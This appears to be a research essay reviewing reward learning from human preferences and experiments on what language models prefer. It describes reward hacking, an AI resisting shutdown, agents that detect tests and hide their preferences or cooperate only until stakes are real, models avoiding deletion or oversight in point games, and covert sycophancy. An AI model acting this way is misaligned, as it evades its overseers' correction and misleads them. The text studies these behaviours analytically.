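Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show that rewarding a means can be disastrous, even though it encourages an agent to go about a task as a person would. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, from which it occasionally gets a chance to reach a goal by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state. The table describes the case where the goal is worth $M=100$ points and the chance of leaving the common state is $\varepsilon=0.01$ per step. The last column shows how much better it is to be in each state than in the common one, if the agent acts optimally.

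| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays | Value relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state 1% of the time | Remains | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains | 97.06 |
| Goal | 100 | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state | 99.03 |

The intended policy is always to move. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent maximises a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. A full round earns 105 proxy points, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the intermediate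 state would have the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of mistake conflation, and measure it by the share $\beta$ of value that has got into the reward:

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and the constants $c>0$ and $k$ allow for differences of scale that don't affect any choice. In the example, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent, and the proxy reward of 5 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 6%. The first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, the agent will end up earning −1 if the goal is valuable enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

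The failure also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward over an endless future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value staying in the intermediate state at 50 proxy points and always moving at about 102, so it would go on to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying would be worth 500 points and moving only about 203, so it would stay.

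A second theorem shows how a standard learning method can produce this error. Suppose a person sees pairs of clips, each showing one step from the same starting state. The reward of that state is the same in both clips, so she chooses only by the value of the states that follow. A method that assumes she is comparing rewards will treat those values as rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. In the example, the intermediate state gets a proxy reward of 97.06, compared with 99.03 for the goal.

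A third theorem shows that an agent trained on this learned reward always gets stuck if $M$ is greater than $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a goal worth 1.02 points is enough, so complete conflation can trap the agent even when the goal's reward isn't very large. If the clips were longer, the method would learn a mixture of reward and value, which may also trap the agent.

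### Where agents could get stuck

Marklund and colleagues attribute the damage conflation does in the example to two properties of the environment. The agent can't return often to the high-reward state, and it can spend unlimited time in another state that has high value but a reward well below average. They expect severe failures in other environments with both properties.

One of their examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion such as handwashing, perhaps for a minute at first and later for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices is likely to give some reward for the one-minute exercise, since it is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the program gets no more reward from treating her, so it might get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

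A familiar worry is that an AI system would resist being switched off because it has to be running to achieve almost any goal. Conflating means with ends could also keep a system from shutting down, even when shutting down is what people want it to do. If the learned reward gives points for steps towards shutdown, the system could keep taking those steps and never finish, because it would earn no more points once it was off.

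Both examples are hypothetical, but agents have behaved like this when designers hand-wrote rewards for means. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without completing a lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, circled the destination instead of arriving.

The evidence from learned rewards is less clear. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that a trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely, which they attribute to a learned reward for high-value states. In *Private Eye*, the agent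 paced below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

People's expectations may not be the cause, though. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a person chose between clips, using the actual game score. The faulty rewards probably came from those experiments. A clip that ends with the key also shows what the agent did just before, so the learned reward for the ladder may have been high simply because the ladder appeared in the same clips as the key.

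The human judges in the study provide more direct evidence. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The rewards learned from their choices trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. In three of the nine games, agents did clearly worse with human judges than with the program.

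Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures only when they froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it. If the judging continued during training, new comparisons could correct the reward once the agent began to exploit it. This is encouraging, but the correction depends on judges who can recognise that the agent is stuck. A person who sees a 1.7-second clip and thinks the top of the ladder is a good place to be might keep rewarding the agent for being there.

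Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight conflation only for the three-state example and leave a more general one for future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. In the therapist example, they expect that any sensible provider would notice the problem and fix it, but that the program might then get stuck on some other means.

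### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People may also judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but few people would prefer it.

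Their alternative is to measure a clip's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting state. If actions have predictable results, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(h)=V_*(s_0)-\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V_*(s_T)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the bootstrapped return, with the best achievable value replacing the person's own estimate. Under the regret model, escaping from a bad position, as the second car did, therefore counts in a clip's favour. When two clips start in the same state, $V_*(s_0)$ is the same for both, so the clip with the higher bootstrapped return has less regret.

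Knox and colleagues tested the regret model with a delivery game, in which a van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost a point or two per step. They taught people the game and its rewards, then collected 1,812 choices between clips from 50 participants. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more. The regret model also predicted their choices better, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These figures correspond roughly to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so there was still much that neither model could predict.

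The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people know the best policy. If someone wrongly believes that the treasure robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, she will prefer the clip that goes left. As Marklund and Van Roy point out, an observer who knows the grid doesn't work this way, and assumes she knows it too, will conclude that something on the left is rewarding. Fitting $r$ and $V$ together avoids this mistake, because $V$ can then represent her false belief.

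If people judge by regret but an engineer uses a method that assumes partial return, the method will learn the advantage of each action, $A_*(s,a)=Q_*(s,a)-V_*(s)$, which is the long-run value of the action minus that of the state. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that treating advantage as reward is harmless if the method learns the advantage exactly. The agent's total reward is then at most zero, and it reaches zero only by taking a best action at every step. In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.97, so the agent moves on. If value were treated as reward, the agent would instead receive 97 points for every step it stayed.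 Value is high wherever the prospects are good, so an agent can keep collecting it without moving, but staying when it should move always has a negative advantage.

A learned advantage function is only approximate, and an error that adds the same constant to every step can be serious. The constant doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the data don't determine it. Suppose the three-state game ended at the goal. Waiting one more step in the intermediate state would then have an advantage of −1. If the learned function were 2 points too high everywhere, waiting would earn 1 point per step, and the agent would wait forever to avoid ending the game. If the function were too low, an agent could rush to end a game that it ought to continue.

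Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds. They predicted that an agent would avoid ending the game if it could earn a positive total by looping, and would try to end it if every loop lost points. They compared this agent with one that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction about which would do better was right in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of the game, where nothing more happens, reduced the error by giving the method a fixed zero point. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the error altogether, because adding a constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest.

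They suggest that training chatbots such as ChatGPT on human preferences can be understood this way. Developers generally train the system to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without adding up scores over a conversation. It's hard to see why they should ignore later turns if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if the scores are advantages, which already account for what a reply leads to.

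However, even a perfect advantage function is only harmless in the environment for which people judged it. Vegetables have a higher advantage for Alice than ice cream because no healthy ice cream is available. If healthy ice cream comes on the market, an assistant that learned only the old advantages will keep serving vegetables, while one that learned her rewards could work out that she would now prefer the ice cream.

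### Taking the consequences away

An observer who can change the consequences of a choice can rely less on assumptions about how people choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines an action's instrumental value by comparing it with an alternative. The agent takes one action or the other, then continues by the same rule, and the difference in the expected result depends on what the agent gives up for each action and what else is available. One can split this difference into $e+m$, where $e$ is how much better the action is in itself and $m$ is how much better its consequences are. For Alice, vegetables have an $e$ of −5 and an $m$ of 8, while for her sister, $e$ is 3 and $m$ is 0. Both sums are 3, but changing $m$ can show how the two cases differ.

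The most direct test is to remove the payoff. If Alice learned that vegetables were no healthier than ice cream, $m$ would be zero and she would switch to ice cream, while her sister would carry on as before. A switch shows that the payoff decided the choice, but not that the action had no appeal of its own. Their cousin might enjoy vegetables at 2 points and ice cream at 3, and she would also switch, even though she likes vegetables.

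If the chooser doesn't switch, she may want the thing for itself. But she may also not believe the news, be acting out of habit, or get some other benefit that the observer has overlooked, such as a lower price. Repeating the test later helps identify habit, because people usually drop a pointless habit eventually. This won't help with a trained machine that no longer learns, such as the agent that had come to favour energy.

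Habits are usually less flexible than goals, however. If an agent kept collecting useless keys, an observer could put the keys behind an unfamiliar obstacle. If the agent found a new way to reach them, it would be hard to describe it as merely repeating a routine. If it failed, it might have had only a habit, or it might have wanted the keys but been unable to work out how to get them.

Ending the episode straight after the choice removes every later payoff, including those the observer hasn't thought of. As Knox and colleagues note, judging two clips by regret amounts to judging them by partial return when both start in the same state, end the episode and involve no chance. Suppose an agent has one step left and is standing next to a key, with every chest out of reach. If it takes the key, it apparently values keys for themselves. If it takes keys earlier in the game but not on the last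 step, it probably wants them to open chests.

This test works only if the agent knows that the episode is about to end. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their Atari agents, which therefore had no reason to act differently on the last step. Even an agent that knows the episode is ending may have something to gain afterwards, because its last choice still has consequences if it suspects a test and expects its developers to use the results to decide whether to retrain it. It might leave the key alone to hide its interest in keys, or take it because it thinks the developers want it to.

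An observer can't end an episode for Alice, because her health will still matter tomorrow. With people, the observer can instead compare two courses of action that lead to the same situation, so that later consequences can't explain a preference between them. For example, the commuter could choose between two drives that both get her to the office at nine. If she prefers the quiet one, she seems to like quiet for its own sake. But if she uses the quiet drive to rehearse for a meeting, she arrives better prepared, so the two drives lead to different situations. The observer has to include everything she cares about in the description of where she ends up, which requires already knowing a good deal about her.

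### Changing what the action leads to

Offering another route to the same result keeps the payoff but makes the original action unnecessary. If Alice could get the same health benefit from ice cream, $m$ would fall to zero and she would switch. This test shows whether an agent also wants the original route for its own sake, whereas blocking that route shows whether the agent is pursuing the result at all.

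The test could help explain why an AI system resists being shut down halfway through a task. If it wants to keep running only to finish the task, it should stop resisting when another system is ready to finish the task equally well, whereas it should go on resisting if it wants to keep running for its own sake. But it might also go on resisting because it doubts that the other system will do the job, because running serves another goal that the replacement wouldn't pursue, or because training simply made it persistent. If it stops resisting, it may have wanted only to finish the task, or it may have recognised a test and decided to cooperate until the stakes are real.

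A switch can also be misleading if the new route is more attractive in itself. Someone who enjoys vegetables may still take a vitamin pill instead because it is quicker. The new route should therefore be about as easy and as pleasant as the old one. A machine must also be able to recognise the new route. An agent that has never seen an unlocked chest might keep fetching keys because it hasn't learned that it can open the chest by lifting the lid.

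Changing the consequences by different amounts gives more information than removing them. Suppose an observer varies what happens when an agent collects a key. The key can open a chest worth 2 points, do nothing, or trigger a penalty of 2 points. The table shows how often three agents would collect the key if their choices are Boltzmann-rational with a sensitivity of 1, except where habit determines the choice.

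| Agent | Key gains 2 points | Key does nothing | Key loses 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants keys only for what they open | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Also values a key in itself at 2 points | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Collects keys from habit, or hasn't noticed the change | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The middle column alone can't separate an agent that values keys from one that collects them out of habit. Langosco and colleagues' mazes with surplus keys resemble that column, which is one reason their results don't settle the question. All three columns together show whether the agent responds to the consequences, and whether any tendency remains when the consequences are neutral. The consequences must also cover a wide enough range. An agent that valued a key at 10 points would collect it more than 99.9% of the time in every column, and would appear to act from habit until the penalty approached 10.

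False beliefs can produce the same pattern as habit. An agent that thinks the key still opens a chest will keep collecting it, even if it wants only what is in the chest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats it as a separate empirical question whether a learned system recognises an incentive and acts on it. An observer can check this by attaching the new consequence to something the agent plainly doesn't want for its own sake, such as pressing a blank button. If the agent doesn't learn to avoid a button that takes away 2 points, its persistence with the keys is little evidence that it wants them for their own sake.

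An agent that suspects a test could imitate the first row of the table to hide its attachment to keys. The observer can make the agent give up more by doing this if keys are made more useful for its other goals, or can make the tests harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary tasks. The observer can also describe the new consequences to a language model and ask questions to check that it understood them. Correct answers would show that the model followed the description, but not that it believed the consequences were real.

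## What language models choose when they are given a choice

An observer can ask a language model which of two things it prefers, rather than inferring this from its movements as with a maze agent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and allowed only the answers A and B. They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

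From the answers, they estimated a utility for each event, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. An event $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, and the model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability much as the logistic function does. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 92% of the time.

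These utilities fitted the answers well. For GPT-4o, they correctly predicted the favoured event in 92.0% of the pairs that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a large model, the researchers could estimate the utilities from internal activations almost as accurately as from the answers.

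Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They report some alarming ones, including models that valued their own existence above human well-being. But a model can rank events consistently without wanting any of them. For example, a model that always picked the event most people would call better would give consistent answers, and a larger model would presumably do so more consistently. The alarming rankings fit this explanation less well, though a model could have picked them up from its training text. The answers also have no consequences for the model, because its choices are never carried out.

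### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists usually trust a choice more when the chooser bears its consequences, and they call the preference it shows a revealed preference. Anthropic has published some revealed-preference results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) lists three such cards, one from 2025 on the Claude 4 models and two from 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The cards examine only five task properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

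Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every trial, the model named its choice on the first line and then had to do the task it had chosen.

In the first experiment, a model chose between a list and another list twice as long. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke meanings for acronyms). Most lists had between 5 and 160 items, and each model made 900 choices. A model might prefer to write less whatever the task, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks at the same length of output. They call a model tedium-averse if it picks the short list more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

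Most models were averse to tedium, and the more capable ones were generally more averse. Among the nine models that always reason before they answer, the correlation between tedium aversion and general capability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't, it was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

Another explanation is that models avoid long tedious lists because longer lists are more likely to contain mistakes. Roman numerals, unlike metaphors, are either right or wrong. A model that gets 99% of items right has a 45% chance of completing 80 items without a mistake, but only a 20% chance with 160. Picking the short list could then be a means to a correct answer. Researchers could test this by giving the model a calculator, or by telling it that a few mistakes don't matter.

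The second experiment used questions. Wang and colleagues took 180 real ones from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 artificial ones that they call "leisure" questions. A model saw two questions from different categories and answered the one it preferred. The researchers converted 900 such choices per model into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B+\alpha)/400}}$$

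Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the scores of the two questions, A is shown first, and $\alpha$ measures how much the model favours the first position. Apart from $\alpha$ and the scale, this is the same formula Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents.

Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other categories. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting ranked next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, and a gap of that size means a model would pick the top category over the bottom one 97% of the time.

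Wang and colleagues then used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of each of 15 features with the others held constant. The last column of the table below gives some of these effects as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model picks it |
|---|---|---|
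| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene wording | −463 | 7% |

A third experiment offered models pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations. The models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about sectors of the economy than they had about categories of question, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53, compared with 0.79.

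Wang and colleagues regard all these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to do the task it picks. In experiments with people, this requirement makes a choice informative because we already know that people care how they spend the next hour. The experiment with language models is partly meant to find out whether they care which task they do, so the requirement doesn't show that the consequences of a choice matter to them.

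### Questions with unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues call the effect of −310 points "covert sycophancy". They suggest that training models not to flatter users may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it, so that models now avoid subjects on which honesty would be unwelcome. However, the models in this experiment could always choose another question. In ordinary use they can't, so we can't tell from these choices whether a model would dodge an unwelcome answer or give it plainly. The models also preferred questions from people in distress, so they weren't simply avoiding emotional subjects.

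The size of the effect depends on who decides which truths are uncomfortable. The 20 models labelled the questions, and Wang and colleagues used each model's own labels to estimate its preferences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement about uncomfortable truths was 0.57. For the other features, it ranged from 0.30 for whether a question was ambiguous to 0.82 for whether it was obscene. When the researchers instead used the most common label for each question, the new estimates for all features correlated with the old ones at 0.64. The estimates for uncomfortable truths and obscene wording were among those that changed most.

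The researchers argue that these changes strengthen their claim, because a model seems to avoid a question most strongly when the model itself labels it uncomfortable. But whatever makes a model avoid a question could also make it more likely to label the question uncomfortable, which would exaggerate the effect. Uncomfortable truths were still among the most avoided features when the shared labels were used, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

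### What the "leisure" questions measure

To make the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues asked every model to write 20 essays on subjects of its choice. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then read essays from this set and wrote questions that could have prompted them. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special. The answers to leisure questions therefore resemble what models write when they are given no subject.

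This makes the preference for leisure hard to interpret. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so the essays it produces without instructions are texts it was already likely to write. It may pick the fungi question simply because that question leads to such a text. That would still be a preference in the sense of a disposition to choose, and the experiment shows that the tendency affects choices between questions as well as the choice of an essay subject. But "leisure" suggests that the model values the activity for its own sake, or as a break from work, and the experiment provides no evidence of either.

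Models may also like the leisure questions for other reasons. The questions are mostly open-ended and harmless, and it is hard to get the answer badly wrong. The one about fungi could almost be a concept explanation question, and that category was popular too. It would help to have Llama write questions for ordinary helpful answers in the same way. If models liked those just as much, the appeal of the leisure questions would have little to do with free time.

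What models chose to do also depended on the setting. When they could only write, a model labelled 336 of the 400 essays contemplative, and memory was the most common theme. When Wang and colleagues gave them "free time" with a terminal and access to the web, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Each prompt may bring out a different habit. The models could also have lasting preferences that lead to different choices when different activities are available, just as people spend a free hour differently when there is a piano in the room.

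### Whether training explains these preferences

Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to train them to avoid it. Contemplative essays have little to do with what developers reward, and it isn't obvious why training would make a model avoid real estate.

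These are good reasons to think that nobody intended the preferences, but training could still have produced them. Nobody intended Langosco and colleagues' agent to collect useless keys either, and its training fully explains why it did. Similarly, rewarding a model for correct answers could lead it to avoid long lists in which it is likely to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues also attribute covert sycophancy to training, because human raters used to reward flattery.

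The aversion to real estate could come from the particular tasks. The researchers point out that the tasks differ in many ways besides their sector. For instance, the prompt warned that the files for some tasks would arrive only later, and a model might avoid tasks that seem to depend on missing files.

A direct test of where these preferences come from would compare each model with an earlier version trained only to predict text, before developers trained it to be an assistant. Wang and colleagues had no access to such versions, so they couldn't tell which preferences come from the original text and which from later training. Calling the preferences "emergent" mostly means, for now, that nobody has traced their cause.

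### Capability and the order of the options

More capable models made more consistent choices. They were less likely to prefer question A to B, B to C, and C to A (a correlation of −0.67 with capability), and their preferences between two questions were stronger on average (a correlation of 0.51). Mazeika and colleagues had found the same pattern in stated preferences.

Many models favour an option because of its position, and changes in this bias may be a simpler explanation for part of this trend. In the GDPval experiment, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 Elo points towards the first task, which means that it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks with odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases on average, perhaps because they considered both options properly.

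Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and removed the effect of position from the Elo scores, so position bias can't explain why leisure questions score well. But they counted cycles in the raw choices, where a strong position bias creates apparent contradictions. When they left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened slightly for the questions, to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

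The researchers prefer the figures for all models because a model that always picks the first option is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how predictable a model will be, but less helpful for finding out whether capable models have more settled preferences about work, since a model that starts reading both options carefully will produce fewer cycles even if its preferences stay the same.

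### What a model gives up points for

In these experiments, a model that chose its preferred task gave up only the other task. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would also give up points for what they preferred. The researchers told eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to earn as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, each worth that number of points. But picking 3 brought a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, human oversight or reduced computing power, or a chance of deletion. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model some free time. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model at each level.

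The models responded very differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro never reacted to any penalty. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored everything except deletion, which it avoided whenever the chance was above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% chance of deletion for one extra point, but not a 50% chance. Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only five of the 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward.

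The zero level was a useful control, because a model that understands the offer should ignore a penalty or reward of zero. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o failed this test for both shutdown and free time, passing up the third point about 90% of the time even at zero. It seems to have reacted more to the words than to the offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues also tested, made the same choice however much free time it was offered. So the preference for "leisure" questions doesn't seem to carry over to a game that explicitly offers free time.

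However, the criteria for coherence were strict. To count as smooth, a model's choices had to move in the same direction at every step from 0 to 10, and random variation in 50 answers can easily prevent that. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices went from one extreme to the other as the loss of capabilities grew, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. The only smooth response, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also to a loss of capabilities, but the prompt for that penalty mistakenly defined its scale in terms of shutdown, so it's unclear whether Gemini was avoiding the loss of capabilities or shutdown.

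Mikaelson and colleagues then tested whether the models avoided penalties for their own sake or only because of their consequences. A model might avoid shutdown because it couldn't earn points in later rounds while it was off. The researchers therefore told the models that this was the final round, which removed any later payoffs. If the models had avoided shutdown only to keep earning points, they should now accept it.

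Most of the models did not change their choices in the final round as the theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Opus 4.1 avoided deletion as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted penalties less often, when it should have had less reason to avoid them. GPT-4o became less concerned about computing power, as predicted, but it also began to avoid oversight at about half the previous severity, although oversight doesn't threaten future points.

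The researchers see GPT-5 as partial support for the instrumental explanation, because its aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the slope of its response changed only from −0.20 to −0.16. The final-round version had a fifth as many answers, and with so few, even an unchanged slope of −0.20 would probably have just missed significance. So GPT-5's motive may not have changed.

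The test was also weak because the original prompt described a single choice and didn't mention later rounds, so models may have treated every round as the last. If they did, they had no expectation of later rounds for the final-round announcement to remove. Even a model that did expect more rounds could have had other reasons to avoid deletion, since losing its weights would also stop it from doing anything outside the game.

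None of the penalties happened either. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't carry out most of them through the models' public interfaces. Their results are therefore closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. A model that risked deletion for a point may only have been responding to the prompt as a game.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People often work harder for something they want, so effort could be better evidence of preferences than answers to questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, also work harder for what they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or animals of a given species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the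 choices not used to fit them, so the models' stated preferences were highly consistent.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts but were not told which outcome each was for.

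Across 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties. The table compares this with other changes to the prompt.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort, or none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
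| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The other comparisons rule out some uninteresting explanations for the first result. The models could write better than they usually did, and the judges could tell. The models also wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which makes it less likely that they overlooked the outcomes or treated them all as fiction.

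But the plea for effort changed the texts in ways that are easy to detect. The reports on technical failures became 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A preferred outcome might produce subtler improvements that the judges would miss. Developers had also probably trained the models to resist the harmful outcomes, so the poorer writing may be a trained reaction to certain topics rather than a sign that models generally adjust their effort to the consequences.

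A model could also have a preference and not let it affect its work. We expect a good translator to translate as carefully for a charity she doesn't support as for one she does, and developers train models to do every task well. In that case, Zhou and Ackerman's result would show that this training works. They conclude only that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate the model elsewhere. Their experiment supports that, at least for the models and writing tasks they tested.

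Preferences may affect other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an experiment by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model makes a decision when it gives advice or refuses a request, but in the writing tasks it had no say over which cause the sponsor would fund. The result on effort is therefore only weak evidence that a model's advice is unbiased.

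### The same choice in different words

A preference should also stay the same when the options are reworded but not changed. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the United States Federal Reserve, on ten models with publicly available weights, such as Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. In the dictator game, a model divides a sum of money with another player. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish model should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, although Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

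Cook and colleagues described these choices with a utility function in which unequal shares reduce the value of an offer. If the model offers a share $p$ of the money, the offer is worth

$$v(p)=(1-p)-\alpha\max(1-2p,\,0)-\beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is what the model keeps, $\alpha$ is the penalty for keeping more than half, and $\beta$ is the penalty for giving more than half away. For Phi 4, the fitted $\alpha$ was about 1.5. With that penalty, keeping everything is worth −0.5, less than the 0.5 for an even split. Cook and colleagues cite an $\alpha$ of about 0.42 for people. Taken at face value, this means Phi 4 is considerably more averse to keeping the larger share than a typical person.

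The apparent fairness often depended on how the researchers described the model's role. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when it advised the player who divides the money, but offered about 45% when it took that player's place. Mistral Small 3.1 went from about 1% to 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person, but only to 16% when the prompt addressed the model as "you".

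Cook and colleagues also rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader can sell a position at a discount of $p$, and if the buyer rejects the offer, the trader gets the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as the dictator's, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. In the formula, an offer of zero is best only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Llama 4 Scout's fitted $\alpha$ in the original game was about 2.6, though with a wide margin of error, so a single $\alpha$ can't describe its choices in both games.

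Such a change can be consistent. The buyer in the currency trade is a financial institution, and the trader already owns what is for sale, whereas the players in the dictator game share money that neither has earned. Many people would split a windfall with a stranger but wouldn't give a bank a discount. The fitted function leaves out who receives the money and who owned it, so the preference may be stable and the function incomplete.

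The models may also have recognised the original game. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, some models referred to research on how people play it, and Phi 4 defended its offer as closer to human behaviour. The currency version seems to work partly by making the game harder to recognise. A model that offered half may therefore have been trying to answer well by matching the research, rather than acting out of concern for the other player.

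Wording affected the researchers' measurements of patience in a different way. The models played a worker who receives a job offer each day and can either accept that wage permanently or collect unemployment benefit and wait for a better one. The lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, since a more patient worker waits for a higher wage. The researchers also presented the same problem as the sale of a financial asset. For Mistral Small 3.1, the fitted discount factor was about 0.18 for the asset and 0.64 for the job. Phi 4 showed the opposite pattern, with about 0.58 for the asset and 0.20 for the job.

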